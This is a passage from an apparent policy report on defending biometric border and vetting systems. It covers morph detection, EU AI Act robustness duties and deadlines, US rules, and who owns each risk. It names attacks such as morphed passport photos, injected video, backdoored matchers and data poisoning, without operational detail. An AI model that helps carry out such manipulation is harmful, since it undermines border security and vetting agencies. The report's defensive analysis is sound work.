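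Stricter thresholds take more staff time. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set a morph detector according to how likely morphs are and how many alarms their staff can investigate. A passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and can examine 30 false alarms a day needs a false detection rate of 0.3% or less. It will miss more morphs than an office with a larger staff. For online enrolment, they suggest that an agency could use a more sensitive setting and send everyone it flags to an office, though this works only if those people can reach one.

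Secrecy can also block repairs, even though it is meant to allow time for them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes an inspector general's classified report on undercover tests in which investigators tried to get simulated weapons or explosives past TSA screeners. The report identified serious vulnerabilities, and five months later TSA had not responded, according to internal communications that CBS News reviewed. The tests did not involve face matching, but the response to classified findings about a face matcher could stall in the same way.

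Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the technology is worth having. PCLOB could not evaluate how much face recognition adds to security because TSA had no figures for the impostors the technology catches and no estimate of those it misses, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. An agency could keep its test methods secret and still publish how many planted cases it ran and how many it caught. Attackers would learn something from a poor result, but publishing it would also inform the legislators who fund the system.

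### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to guard against some of these attacks. Under Article 15, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. The legal text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such measures only "where appropriate" and sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between their legal terms and those used in machine learning research.

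The duty does not yet apply, because an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it. High-risk systems for biometrics and migration were due to comply from 2 August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use have longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the separate timetable for the EU's large databases, including the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS.

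| Kind of AI system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for biometrics, migration or employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use before the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI components of large EU databases, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

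An agency that installs a new matcher in the Entry/Exit System in July 2027 therefore has almost three and a half years before it must comply, while one that waits until 2028 must comply at once. This gives agencies a reason to install software early, before developers have had to show that it resists poisoning.

Some gaps in the Act will remain even after all of it applies. Its list of high-risk uses omits software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who he claims to be, and makes an exception for checking travel documents. Article 15 therefore probably covers watchlist searches but not passport gates, where someone would use a morphed photo. The list does include software that assesses the security risk of people who want to enter. But the Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people have written, so it may not cover a vetting system of that kind.

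The Act's national security exclusion covers AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. This would normally include an intelligence service's own vetting software, but not a border agency's face matcher that also serves immigration control. The Act may therefore not apply to the systems that screen people with access to the most valuable secrets, though national rules may.

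Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, which is a short time for investigating a passport that is valid for ten years.

### What American rules require

The United States has no comparable general law for its border systems. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in control. These requirements apply only to AI with that label, which CBP removed from one of its identity tools without explanation. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work. The White House can change the memorandum without approval from Congress.

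DHS has its own directive on face recognition, which requires performance testing and protections against discrimination and improper surveillance, but its status is uncertain. PCLOB reported in 2025 that DHS had removed the directive from its public website and had not confirmed whether it was still policy. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told senators in May 2025 that it remained in place but was under review. According to Biometric Update, it is unclear whether the review changed it.

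Congress has dealt with suppliers more firmly than with testing. In December 2017 it banned federal use of anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". The ban covered Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which an earlier DHS order had left out. A 2018 law barred agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, or systems that depend on it. But a buyer can't enforce a ban on components it doesn't know about, such as the Russian code allegedly inside the FBI's fingerprint software. A list of components and who wrote them, backed by the right to inspect the components, would do more to reveal such code than a list of banned companies.

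### Who owns the risk?

The organisation that could stop an attack is often not the one it harms. The table is inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Who can best stop it | Who suffers if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Morph in a passport | The passport office that accepts the photograph | Every country the traveller enters |
| Genuine passport in a false name | The visa office or border agency that searches old records | The same country |
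| Mask, patch or injected video | Whoever runs the camera or the online service | The agency that relies on the result |
| Backdoor in a matcher | The vendor | Every customer that installs it |
| Deleted or planted record | The owner of the database | Every agency that consults it |

A vendor knows its model but not which travellers are spies. A security service may know some of them and could supply realistic cases to plant as tests, but every photograph it gives a border agency reveals some of what it knows. An auditor can find a weakness but can't order a repair, as TSA's rejection of a recommendation shows. The AI Act makes the developer responsible for resisting poisoning, though the developer doesn't run the watchlist or decide how many officers staff the gates.

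Only the border agency, or the vetting agency for clearances, can bring the defences together, because it chooses the vendor, sets the threshold, controls the records and decides what happens after an alarm. It should be responsible for the risk, and its contracts should require signed models, prompt notice of any tampering and access for independent testers. Although it can't control another country's passport office, it can decide how far to trust that office's photographs.

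No published American or European rule appears to make one named official responsible for countering hostile manipulation of all three targets: the photograph, the model and the records. The five recommendations from the audit of TSA's computer accounts went to the agency's chief information officer, information assurance staff and personnel managers. All five were still open when Biometric Update reported on them.
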